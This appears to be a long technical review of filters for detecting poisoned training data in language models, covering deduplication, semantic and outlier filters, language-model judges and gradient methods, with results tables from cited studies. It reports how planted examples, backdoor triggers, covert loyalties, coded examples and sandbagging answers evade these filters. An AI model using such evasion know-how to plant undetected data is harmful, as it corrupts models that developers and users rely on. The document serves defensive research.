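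The exact filter deletes a long passage (for instance, 50 words) if it also occurs in another document. The fuzzy filter uses MinHash to look for similar documents and counts two as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

| Planted text | Exact filter | Highest edit similarity |
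|---|---|---|
| A random 10-character string, copied into 10 existing pages | Missed it | 0.29 |
| A 100-token passage, copied into 25 existing pages | Removed about half | 0.63 |
| 25 separately worded documents about an invented dish | Missed them | 0.48 |

The fuzzy filter caught nothing because no pair of documents reached the 0.8 similarity threshold. The exact filter probably removed only half of the copied passages because it ran only once and deletes one occurrence from each matching pair. The longest phrase that recurred in the separately worded documents was "The Heritage Pie is a", which appeared five times and was much too short to count as a match.

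The copied passage is the more surprising failure, because every copy was identical. The fuzzy filter compares whole documents, and the rest of each page was different. MinHash has the same weakness. If two unrelated 400-word pages contain the same 100-word passage, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.14, and with 14 bands of 8 hashes the chance that they become a candidate pair is about two in a million. Whole-document deduplication is therefore poorly suited to catching text inserted into other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that adding it made no difference to the survival of planted web comments.

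Cui and colleagues also trained small models on the planted texts without filtering them. Identical copies had the strongest effect and documents in varied styles the weakest, but the difference mostly disappeared as the number of documents grew. If the same holds for harmful text, deduplication forces a planter to give up the most effective method, but this matters little to anyone who can plant enough documents. The filtering test was small and measured only what stayed in the data, so any claim about how a model trained on the filtered data would behave is an inference.

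*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) studies a parallel case outside training, in which attackers plant images and captions in a database that a model searches while answering. Removing duplicates by hash left only one of the planted images for a question when they were identical, and the attack became much weaker. The same filter had no effect when an image generator had made each image separately.

Some pipelines handle inserted passages by comparing parts of documents. After MinHash, Ettinger and colleagues searched for any string of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words, that occurred more than once. Deleting the surplus occurrences removed 14% of the remaining text. This search should catch a 100-word passage copied into otherwise unrelated pages, but a copied sentence is too short. It also leaves at least one occurrence of every string, and because the team split the data into 57 parts for this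 step, a widely copied passage could survive once in each part. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares paragraphs instead. Its program keeps a compact record of the word sequences it has already processed, drops paragraphs made up mostly of those sequences, and removes a document if enough of its paragraphs are duplicates.

### Deduplication at Reflection

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and its pipeline shows how the methods fit together at that scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes three stages:

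1. The program hashes every document and removes exact copies.
2. It computes MinHash signatures from overlapping token sequences and uses bands to find candidate pairs.
3. It measures the edit distance between the documents in each pair and, if they are similar enough, removes the one with the lower rank.

The last stage uses edit distance to correct a weakness of MinHash, which ignores the order of a document's word sequences. Edit distance takes order into account, so two pages with the same stock sentences in a different arrangement are less likely to count as duplicates. A document's rank depends on its source and quality, with fixed rules for ties. For source code, Reflection prefers the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity.

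Reflection designed the pipeline to be fast and to miss few duplicates, and accepts some false positives in return. For very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, the pipeline sometimes skips the edit-distance check and removes documents by rank alone. Across the four parts of Reflection's web data (general English, science, code and mathematics), deduplication reduced 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. The loss ranged from 36% in mathematics to 53% in general English. Removing a few hundred planted copies would not noticeably change these totals.

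Another part of the pipeline might be more useful to a developer who has already found a planted text. To keep test questions out of the training data, Reflection breaks each question into sequences of 13 tokens and removes any training document that contains at least 30% of them. The percentage is based only on the question's sequences, so the length of the document doesn't matter. A developer could replace the test question with a known planted passage and find copies of it inside much longer pages, where MinHash would miss them. This would find only text that repeats the passage's wording.

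Adjusting bands or thresholds does not make these methods catch paraphrases, because they all compare words. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) cleaned a collection of factual claims using MinHash with a threshold of 0.7. It caught claims in nearly the same words but missed paraphrases, so they added a comparison by meaning. The pipeline for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a family of small language models, also adds one.

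## Semantic similarity and outlier detection

To compare texts by meaning, a program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One small, popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for every text.

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

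cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The program multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a model produced only two numbers per text and gave "The ferry leaves at nine" the embedding (0.8, 0.6), "Our boat departs 9 a.m. sharp" (0.6, 0.8) and "Add two eggs to the flour" (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the two boat sentences and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the ferry and egg sentences. The two boat sentences have no words in common, so MinHash would score them as unrelated.

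### Close to what?

A developer who has found a planted example can remove everything close to it in meaning. This should catch rewordings that a search for the original wording misses. It will probably also catch honest text on the same subject, because an article that praises a company can be close in meaning to one that criticises it.

A developer who has no known planted examples can remove text that is far from a clean reference dataset. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses filters of this kind for a model that learns from a stream of examples. The attacker may know the filter's rule but can't change it, because the defender builds it from data the attacker never touches. Depending on the filter's threshold, an attacker either can't push the model to the settings they want or can do so with fairly few examples. Such filters can also remove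 clean text on a new subject, because it too is far from the reference.

It is also possible to remove texts that are too close to one another, which extends deduplication from wording to meaning. The best-known method is SemDeDup, published in 2023. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, applied it to about 21 million web documents on manufacturing, after a round of MinHash. It has three steps:

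1. The program computes an embedding for each document. It splits long documents into pieces of 512 tokens and averages the embeddings of the pieces.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of 1,000 centres, moves every centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, the program removes documents that are closer than 0.15 to another document, so that one of them remains.

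Comparing every pair among 21 million documents would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. Splitting the documents into 1,000 clusters of equal size and comparing only within each cluster cuts that by a factor of 1,000. If distance here means 1 minus cosine similarity, as it usually does, the threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.85.

MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the documents. Armingaud and Besançon do not say how much each contributed, and many of the removed documents may have been near-copies, since their source had been deduplicated only within each web snapshot. They planted no examples, so the effect on a poisoning campaign can only be inferred. If 250 reworded documents all made the same claim and little else, SemDeDup could plausibly reduce them to a handful, which MinHash could not. But SemDeDup could miss a planted paragraph inside a long page. On a page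 of ten pieces, the piece with the paragraph contributes only a tenth of the average, so two pages with the same planted paragraph can still have very different embeddings.

### Looking for a separate group

Other methods search for planted examples as a group. Researchers developed several for backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A poisoned classifier of film reviews might label one review negative because the reviewer hated the film and another because it contains the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference should be visible in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

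Activation clustering begins by training the model on the suspected data. For the examples in each category, the program records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions and uses k-means to split the examples into two groups. If the method works, one group holds the clean examples and the other the planted ones.

K-means returns two groups even when nobody has planted anything, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the developer needs to test whether the split is real. One test is the silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own group than to the other. In image tests described in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), clean sets and sets with backdoored images had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored higher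 than the backdoored ones.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a trained model and work through one category at a time. Write R(xᵢ) for the list of numbers that the model computes for example i, and R̂ for the average of these lists. The program subtracts R̂ from each list and finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them). The outlier score is

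sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The score is squared, so an example scores high if it is far from the average along v in either direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for removing backdoors, leaves out the square and flags only scores well above the mean. That seems riskier, since v and −v describe the same line and the planted examples could be at either end of it.

Suppose 95 clean examples are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and five planted examples sit 10 units away in one direction because they share a trigger. They shift the average 0.5 units towards themselves and raise the variance in that direction from about 1 to about 5.7, so v points towards them. Each planted example scores (10 − 0.5)² ≈ 90, while a typical clean one scores about 1.

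The method works only if the planted examples are distant or numerous enough to determine v. If a share p of the data is planted at distance d, the gap adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction, which is 4.75 in the example above. If the clean data include both code and prose, and the difference between them produces a variance of 9 in another direction, v follows that difference instead, and the planted examples score no higher than the rest. With 250 planted documents among 100 million, the planted ones would have to be more than 600 standard deviations away just to add as much variance as the clean documents already have in one direction.

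Tran, Li and Madry require a cut-off distance along v such that the fraction of clean examples beyond it and the fraction of planted examples within it are both less than ε, the planted share. If 5% of the examples are planted, for instance, both fractions must be below 5%.

For computer code, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, found that one direction was not always enough, so they measured the distance from the average across the top ten directions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5 times the planted share. At least a third of what they removed was therefore clean, and a developer copying this method would need to guess the planted share, which can be low. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on a code model succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was planted.

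An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, needs neither categories nor a trained classifier. It consists of many random trees. Each tree divides the examples at a random value of a randomly chosen number in the embedding, then repeats the process within each group until every example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be isolated after only a few cuts, so the program marks examples with a low average number of cuts as suspicious. For example, with the values 1 to 9 and 100, a random cut between 1 and 100 has a 92% chance of isolating the 100, while isolating the 5 takes at least two cuts. Several values near 100 would each look less unusual, because the first cut would separate them as a group and isolating each one would take more cuts.

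All these methods assume that the planted examples form a separate group from the clean ones. A conspicuous trigger can create such a group, but a subtle one may not. According to the 2021 overview, planted and clean examples did not separate well when the trigger was a single changed pixel in a small image.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are also awkward to use with language models. They require a model already trained on the suspected data, which gives up much of the saving from filtering early. They also examine one category at a time, and a chatbot's training data have no categories. A developer can get around both problems by using ready-made embeddings and treating the data as a single category. Draganov and colleagues used ready-made embeddings with all three methods in *Phantom Transfer*, and none stopped the preference from carrying over.

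### Insecure code without a trigger

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested how well spectral signatures catch planted examples that have no trigger. Each planted example paired an ordinary description of a programming task with insecure Python code that performed it. Improta trained three small code models on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them planted, and ran spectral signatures on each model's internal representations. The table gives the share of planted examples caught.

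| Planted share | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| 10% | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| 15% | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 12% | 2% |

In nearly every case, the filter flagged about 10% of the data, so removing the same number of examples at random would have caught about 10% of the planted ones. The filter clearly did better than that only with CodeT5+. With CodeBERT, the weakest of the three models at writing code, it did worse than chance for most of the proportions of planted data tested. Improta thinks the quality of the model's representations explains much of the difference.

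Activation clustering gave inconsistent results. On data with nothing planted, it flagged 61% of the examples with one way of compressing and clustering the activations, and 1% with another. Its best F1 score was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for spectral signatures, both when 20% of the examples were planted.

A conventional security scanner, which matches code against known unsafe patterns, did better than either. When planted examples made up 5% of the data, it caught 35 of the 60 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. At 20%, its F1 score was 0.70. The scanner detects the harm directly, so the insecure examples don't need to resemble one another. But it requires a description of the harm, which is easier to give for insecure code than for a political preference.

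### "Insider Training"

*Insider Training*, by Draganov and colleagues, is one of the few studies to try several filters on the same planted data and count what each removed. The training was meant to shorten a model's answers and, covertly, to make the model favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The researchers chose one rare subject and one common one to test whether the filters worked equally well on both.

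For supervised fine-tuning, they planted data using much the same method as in *Phantom Transfer*. A model that favoured the target answered 10,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts, and they deleted answers that mentioned the target. All the examples in these sets were planted. For reinforcement learning, they replaced some of 500 Alpaca prompts with prompts that invited the model to talk about the target, and a grading model rewarded praise for it. The planted prompts made up a quarter of the set when the researchers wrote them by hand, and half when they picked them from Alpaca. They picked planted prompts from Alpaca only for the United Kingdom, because Alpaca has too few prompts about turkeys.

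Besides the random-removal control and the word-frequency filter, there were two filters:

- The language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, read up to 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes. It then checked each example against the list.
- The semantic filter compared each example's embedding with others in the suspected data and in a clean reference dataset.

The semantic filter's score for example i is

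Δ(i) = s_internal(i) − s_external(i)

Here s_internal is the cosine similarity between the example and its k-th nearest neighbour in the suspected data, and s_external is the same for the reference data. The researchers set k to 3% of the size of each dataset, so that a large dataset would not look closer just because it had more examples. A positive score means that the example's k-th nearest neighbour is closer in the suspected data than in the reference data. They set the threshold as they had for the word-frequency filter, but with a limit of 1% instead of 5%.

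In the table, the first figure is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. The fully planted fine-tuning sets have no false positive rate.

| Filter | Turkeys, fine-tuning | UK, fine-tuning | Turkeys, reinforcement learning | UK, reinforcement learning, handwritten prompts | UK, reinforcement learning, Alpaca prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
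| Language-model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

In reinforcement learning, the semantic filter caught 68% of the planted turkey prompts (about 85 of 125) and removed about four clean prompts. Everywhere else it caught 6% to 16%. Almost everything it removed from the reinforcement-learning sets about the United Kingdom was planted, so it had detected a real difference, but it missed around nine in ten planted prompts. The turkey prompts were also the only ones for which the filters consistently reduced the model's preference more than random removal did.

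The most likely explanation is that the sets of planted prompts differ in how tightly they cluster. Draganov and colleagues plotted the embeddings of several datasets in two dimensions, and the turkey prompts formed a tighter cluster than the Alpaca prompts about the United Kingdom. A prompt about a turkey sandwich and one about how turkeys recognise faces both mention turkeys. The handwritten prompts about the United Kingdom range from evensong in a country church to shortbread brands and university enrolment. They are probably as spread out as the Alpaca prompts, although the plot does not include them.

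The formula sets k to 15 for a set of 500 prompts. There are 125 planted turkey prompts, so the 15th-nearest neighbour of a turkey prompt is likely to be another turkey prompt, and the internal similarity is high. For the whole of Alpaca, k would be 1,560, but only about 50 examples mention turkeys, so the neighbour at that rank is about something else and the external similarity is low. It is less clear which prompts in the suspected data resemble one about shortbread, while Alpaca has more than 1,100 examples that mention the United Kingdom and many more about food.

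The choice of k also limits which groups the filter can find. If a group makes up less than 3% of the data, each member's k-th neighbour lies outside the group, so the distance to that neighbour would not reflect how tight the group is. In Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, a group would need about 63,000 members to reach 3%. A smaller k would let the filter detect smaller groups, but it would probably also pick up more of the small clusters that occur naturally in clean data.

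The filter had little basis for identifying planted examples in the fine-tuning sets. The prompts were ordinary Alpaca prompts on every subject, the answers no longer mentioned the target, and the sets contained no clean examples for the planted ones to differ from.

A tight cluster may also consist of clean data. Draganov and colleagues included on the same map a clean collection of harmful requests, of the kind labs use to teach models to refuse, and it also formed its own cluster. They ran two filters on that collection, with the thresholds set on general-purpose instructions as before, and measured how much of it each filter removed.

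| Intended false positive rate | Semantic filter | Word-frequency filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

The semantic filter stayed fairly close to the intended rate, but the word-frequency filter would have deleted most of a useful dataset at the loosest setting. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt such filters to the purpose of the data. For example, a developer adding refusal training could include known harmful requests in the reference dataset so that the filter would not treat new ones as unusual.

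### Planted examples from the crowd

Planted examples are usually a much smaller share of the data than in *Insider Training*. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tests a more realistic share, with 100 planted mathematics examples among 5,040 clean ones. The intended shift was a privacy leak, in which the finished model reveals questions other people contributed to its training data.

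Of the three anomaly detectors, CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and flags text that fits them badly. DATE trains a model on small puzzles about the text and flags text on which the model does poorly. SIK converts embeddings into a sparser form in which outliers should be easier to find. After removing duplicates, the researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and had it flag 2% of the remaining data.

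| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of planted items caught. Five of the nine settings caught none. CVDD on responses had the best F1 score, 0.378, with a precision of 36.9%. This means it caught about 38 of 98 planted responses and wrongly flagged about 65 clean ones. That is far better than chance, as flagging 2% at random would catch about two. But Furukawa and Oprea could identify the best setting only because they knew which examples were planted. A developer without that knowledge might have run CVDD on the instructions, which caught none.

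The responses were more revealing probably because the planted ones were themselves mathematics questions, while a normal response is a solution. But the subject and vocabulary were the same, which may be why most of the planted responses still passed as normal.

DATE's 40% recall on instructions is the highest in the table, but its precision was only 2%. Those figures are consistent with DATE flagging about 100 instructions, two of them planted, when only about five distinct planted instructions remained after deduplication. The planted examples evidently reused a few instructions many times. Removing every example that contained a flagged instruction might therefore have eliminated a good part of the planted data. Counting repeated instructions might also have worked better than searching for unusual ones, provided that the clean examples repeated their instructions less often.

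The language model that judged each example caught 4.1% of the planted ones with a precision of 1.7%, which implies that it flagged nearly 5% of the data. Removing the same share of the data at random would have caught about as many planted examples.

### How much damage can outlier removal prevent?

Testing one filter on one dataset doesn't show whether a better filter would work if this one fails, or whether a cleverer attacker would get through if it succeeds. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to settle such questions mathematically by calculating the most damage that any planted examples could do after a filter had removed the outliers.

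They studied simple classifiers with two categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Their filter removes examples that are too far from the average of their category, and also those that are too far from it along the line between the two averages. An attacker can still plant examples, but only in the region that the filter allows. Suppose the number of planted examples is ε times the number of clean ones. For any possible model θ, define

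U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss on any example that the filter allows)

Loss measures how wrong a model is on an example. U is a model's average loss on the clean data plus the planted fraction times its highest loss on any example the filter allows. The smallest value of U across all possible models is an approximate upper limit on the final model's loss, whatever the attacker plants. If some model has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data and a loss of at most 1 on anything the filter allows, then planting 3% cannot push the final model's loss above about 0.07. A stricter filter leaves the attacker fewer bad examples to choose from, which lowers the limit.

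On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, none of the attacks raised the error rate above 4% when the filter used the true averages, even with planted data equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, planting 3% raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter again used the true averages. The model represented each review by counts of 89,527 different words, most of which had no bearing on whether the review was positive. Having so many irrelevant words makes it easier for an attacker to change the model with planted reviews that stay close to the average.

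A real developer has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain planted examples. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this made little difference on the image tasks when the attacker planted 5% or less. At 30%, the planted examples shifted the averages towards themselves, and the error rate on digits reached 40%. Developers who have separate, trusted data therefore have a good reason to build the filter from it.

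In a sequel, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, took the attacker's side against five filters. Each filter removed the 5% of examples in each category that were most extreme by one of these measures:

- distance from the category's average
- distance from that average along the line between the two categories
- loss under a model trained on all the data
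- distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks tested got past the five filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind got past all of them. With 3% planted examples, these attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% in spam detection and from 12% to 29% in classifying film reviews.

Part of the explanation is that planted examples placed close together make one another look normal. The effect is clearest with the nearest-neighbour filter, since an example planted near five others has close neighbours however far the group is from everything else. A group can also shift the main directions of variation towards itself. Training also lowers the loss on a group's members more, because fitting one member means fitting them all. Grouping is less effective against the two filters based on averages, because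 3% of the data cannot move an average very far. To pass those filters, the planted examples had to stay within the permitted distance.

The turkey prompts, however, were detected because they were grouped closely together. The nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated examples, while the semantic filter in *Insider Training* flags examples that have more close neighbours in the suspected data than in clean data. An attacker who groups examples closely to evade the first filter makes them easier to detect with the second, provided the developer has a suitable reference dataset and the group is large enough.

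In both papers, the attacker knew a great deal, including the clean training data and the defender's method, and the models were much simpler than today's language models. Koh and colleagues represented text as word counts, so a planted example did not have to be a grammatical sentence, and a person or a language model reading it might have noticed it at once. Still, planted examples probably need not be outliers in language model training data either, since the planted mathematics examples mostly escaped detection with no special effort to evade the detectors.

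The guarantee does not carry over to neural networks because it requires a convex loss, which roughly means that training has a single lowest point to find. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their limits do not hold when the loss is not convex. The guarantee also assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter has not removed clean examples that matter.

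Even a valid limit of this kind would not rule out many intended shifts, because it applies to the average loss on ordinary inputs. With 250 planted documents among 100 million, ε is 0.0000025. If the loss on any permitted document were at most 20, the planted documents could add no more than 0.00005 to the limit. A model could stay within that limit and still switch to German whenever the trigger appeared, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

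## Models that read the data and methods that trace its influence

A language-model judge can read far more training examples than a person could. It can also easily tell praise from criticism, unlike a filter based on word counts or embeddings. Other filters estimate how training on an example would change the model, instead of judging its content.

### A judge in two stages

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge in two stages:

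1. The program draws up to 1,000 examples at random and gives them to the model as a numbered list. The model decides whether the dataset is poisoned. If it thinks so, it describes what the planted examples would achieve and how to tell them from clean ones.
2. The model reads every example in the dataset separately, together with that description, and marks it for removal or keeps it.

The second stage has no other information about the dataset, so a wrong or vague description makes every later decision unreliable. The sample must also contain enough planted examples for the model to detect them. If someone plants 250 examples in a set of 52,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five. In a set of 2.1 million, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, a sample of 1,000 has only an 11% chance of containing even one. A developer could take a separate sample from each source of data, but would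 then pay for the model to read more examples.

An informed judge skips the first stage because the researchers give it a description of the target and the method. For Catholicism, they listed explicit signs such as "Vatican" and indirect ones such as stained glass or an emphasis on tradition. They also told the judge to watch for statistical patterns, which a model can hardly detect when it reads one example at a time.

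### Patterns across examples

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 400 requests for advice on laptops, and 390 of the answers recommend the same brand. Each answer is reasonable by itself, so a judge that reads them separately has no reason to remove any. A model that reads a hundred of them together would probably detect the repeated brand. It could then name the brand in its description, which the second stage could use to find the individual answers.

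Coded examples are harder to detect, because harmless variations in the answers carry a meaning that only someone with the codebook can read. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two such attacks from earlier work by Davies and colleagues (2025), using ordinary multiple-choice questions. For each attack, they mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 normal ones. An informed judge, this time GPT-5, had both a description of the attack and the codebook, and it removed every coded example and no normal ones. This result does not show whether a judge without the codebook could work out the code from a sample.

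A random sample can miss a rare pattern, so some systems read the whole dataset. The system in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) divides the dataset into chunks, has a model summarise each one, and has another model summarise the summaries. An auditing agent receives the final summary, and can also look up single examples and compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. A pattern with only a few examples in each chunk could still be left out of the summaries. The agent rates the risk of the whole fine-tuning job, so a developer who wants to keep the clean data still has to find the planted examples.

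Even a few flagged training examples can be a useful warning if they are well chosen. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to covertly serve a particular party's interests. In one set of tests, five techniques for examining the finished models from outside detected the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning training examples were, on a scale up to 5. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven examples with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated examples were planted, and at 3.125%, one of three.

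Random picks would have less than a 1% chance of doing as well in the first two cases, but about a 9% chance in the third. Those seven examples would have given a reader good reason to investigate. The counts are too small to show how well the judge would clean a dataset.

### The judge on known attacks

Draganov and colleagues checked their judge on the same earlier datasets as their word-frequency filter. The ordinary judge had to find the theme itself.

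| Dataset | Judge | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" trigger | Ordinary | 100% | 6.0% |
| Hitler persona | Informed | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Informed | 100% | 0% |
| Two coded datasets | Informed | 100% | 0% |
| Clean short answers | Ordinary | None planted | 7.8% |

The first row is the only one where a judge found planted examples without help, and the word-frequency filter had also caught all of them. The judge's false positives there were misaligned examples that lacked the trigger, so a developer might want to remove them anyway.

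The 7.8% removal rate is more worrying because that dataset had no planted examples, and it is more than twice the word-frequency filter's rate. Because its instructions raise the possibility of poisoning, the judge may have picked out a harmless theme and removed every example that fitted it. At the same rate, it would delete about 164,000 clean examples from a set of 2.1 million.

The informed judge's perfect scores show that a language model can recognise planted examples when given a good description. Discovering what to look for is much harder, and in *Insider Training* an ordinary judge caught between 4% and 23% of the planted examples. A description doesn't always help. The planted answers in *Phantom Transfer* show no visible sign of the target, and even the informed judge caught at most 5.8% of them.

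### Forecasting what a dataset will do

A judge might choose better themes if it could predict how training on the data would change a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested such predictions on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each prediction was about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given fault clearly more common.

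Their system first had GPT-5 audit a dataset of 1,000 examples, which it could search and sample. It usually read 100 to 200 of them and wrote a report of up to 200 words on any corrupting patterns. A second model used the report and some raw examples to score how coherently the data pushed towards each fault. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combined these scores with how often each fault had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

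The researchers measured the forecasts by AUC, which is the chance that the system gives a higher forecast to a random case in which the fault emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The full system scored 0.801, while leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A version without access to the dataset still scored 0.736, so much of the system's skill came from information about which faults are common. Reading the data mattered more when the task was to predict which dataset would cause a given fault, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.80.

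Chen and colleagues then gave the forecast to a judge that read examples one at a time. The test set had 500 harmless examples, 250 pieces of sycophantic business advice and 250 coding answers with sandbagging, or deliberately poor work. The judge caught 2% of the sandbagging without the forecast and 21% with it. Some of that gap came from the wording of the instructions, because the judge caught 9% with a more neutral prompt and no forecast.

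They also ran the filter on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. It removed 244, and they fine-tuned several models on the rest. For comparison, they removed 244 conversations at random instead. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
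|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter did better than random removal on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. A fourth model hardly changed under any treatment. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the researchers could not distinguish the filtered model from the unfiltered one.

These conversations contained little misalignment to remove, so they are a weak test of a filter for planted data. A better test replaced 100 of them with sycophantic business advice. Filtering then reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron, while discarding half the data at random did not help. This is decent evidence that the forecast can guide a filter when a tenth of the data is bad. An auditor that reads 200 examples would find it much harder to detect a few hundred planted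 ones among millions.

### The gradient of an example

Training on text that looks harmless can still make a model less safe. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on 100 examples with no harmful content. When they chose the examples by their likely effect on the model, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

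The estimate of an example's effect comes from its gradient. Write L(z) for the model's loss on example z, which is high when the model finds the example improbable. The gradient is

g(z) = ∇L(z)

This is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, a training step moves the parameters the opposite way, by −η g(z), where η is the size of the step. The step also changes the loss on any other text t:

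change in L(t) ≈ −η g(t) · g(z)

If t is a harmful answer and g(t) · g(z) is positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more probable, whatever z is about.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss on a harmful answer has the gradient (3, 1). The dot product with a training example's gradient of (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on that example with a step size of 0.01 lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.07. An example with the gradient (−1, 3) gives 0 and has no effect on the harmful answer. An example with the gradient (−2, 0) gives −6 and makes the harmful answer less probable.

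This describes a single step. In a full training run, the other examples pull the parameters back, and they pull harder in some directions than in others. An influence function accounts for this:

I(z, t) = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

It estimates how the loss on t would change if z counted for slightly more in training. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the training data curves in each direction. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the first product in the example counts a quarter as much, and the total is 6/4 + 1 = 2.5 instead of 7. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it for a large model.

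### A million gradients in an hour

Even without the Hessian, gradients are huge. For a model with 600 million parameters, the gradients of a million examples would fill more than a petabyte at two bytes per number. Reddy and colleagues shrink them in three ways:

- They multiply each layer's gradient by random matrices, which compresses it to a 32-by-32 grid and preserves the products between gradients on average.
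- They approximate each grid by two lists of 32 numbers, so they store 64 numbers instead of 1,024.
- They compute gradients only for the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network.

They also leave out the Hessian, because they need only a ranking. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight graphics processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs about $16.

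Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal information that the text doesn't, using the insecure code that had made models broadly misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiments. They scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by each example's average gradient similarity to harmful answers. Those answers came from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, responding to questions unrelated to programming.

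| Model computing the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

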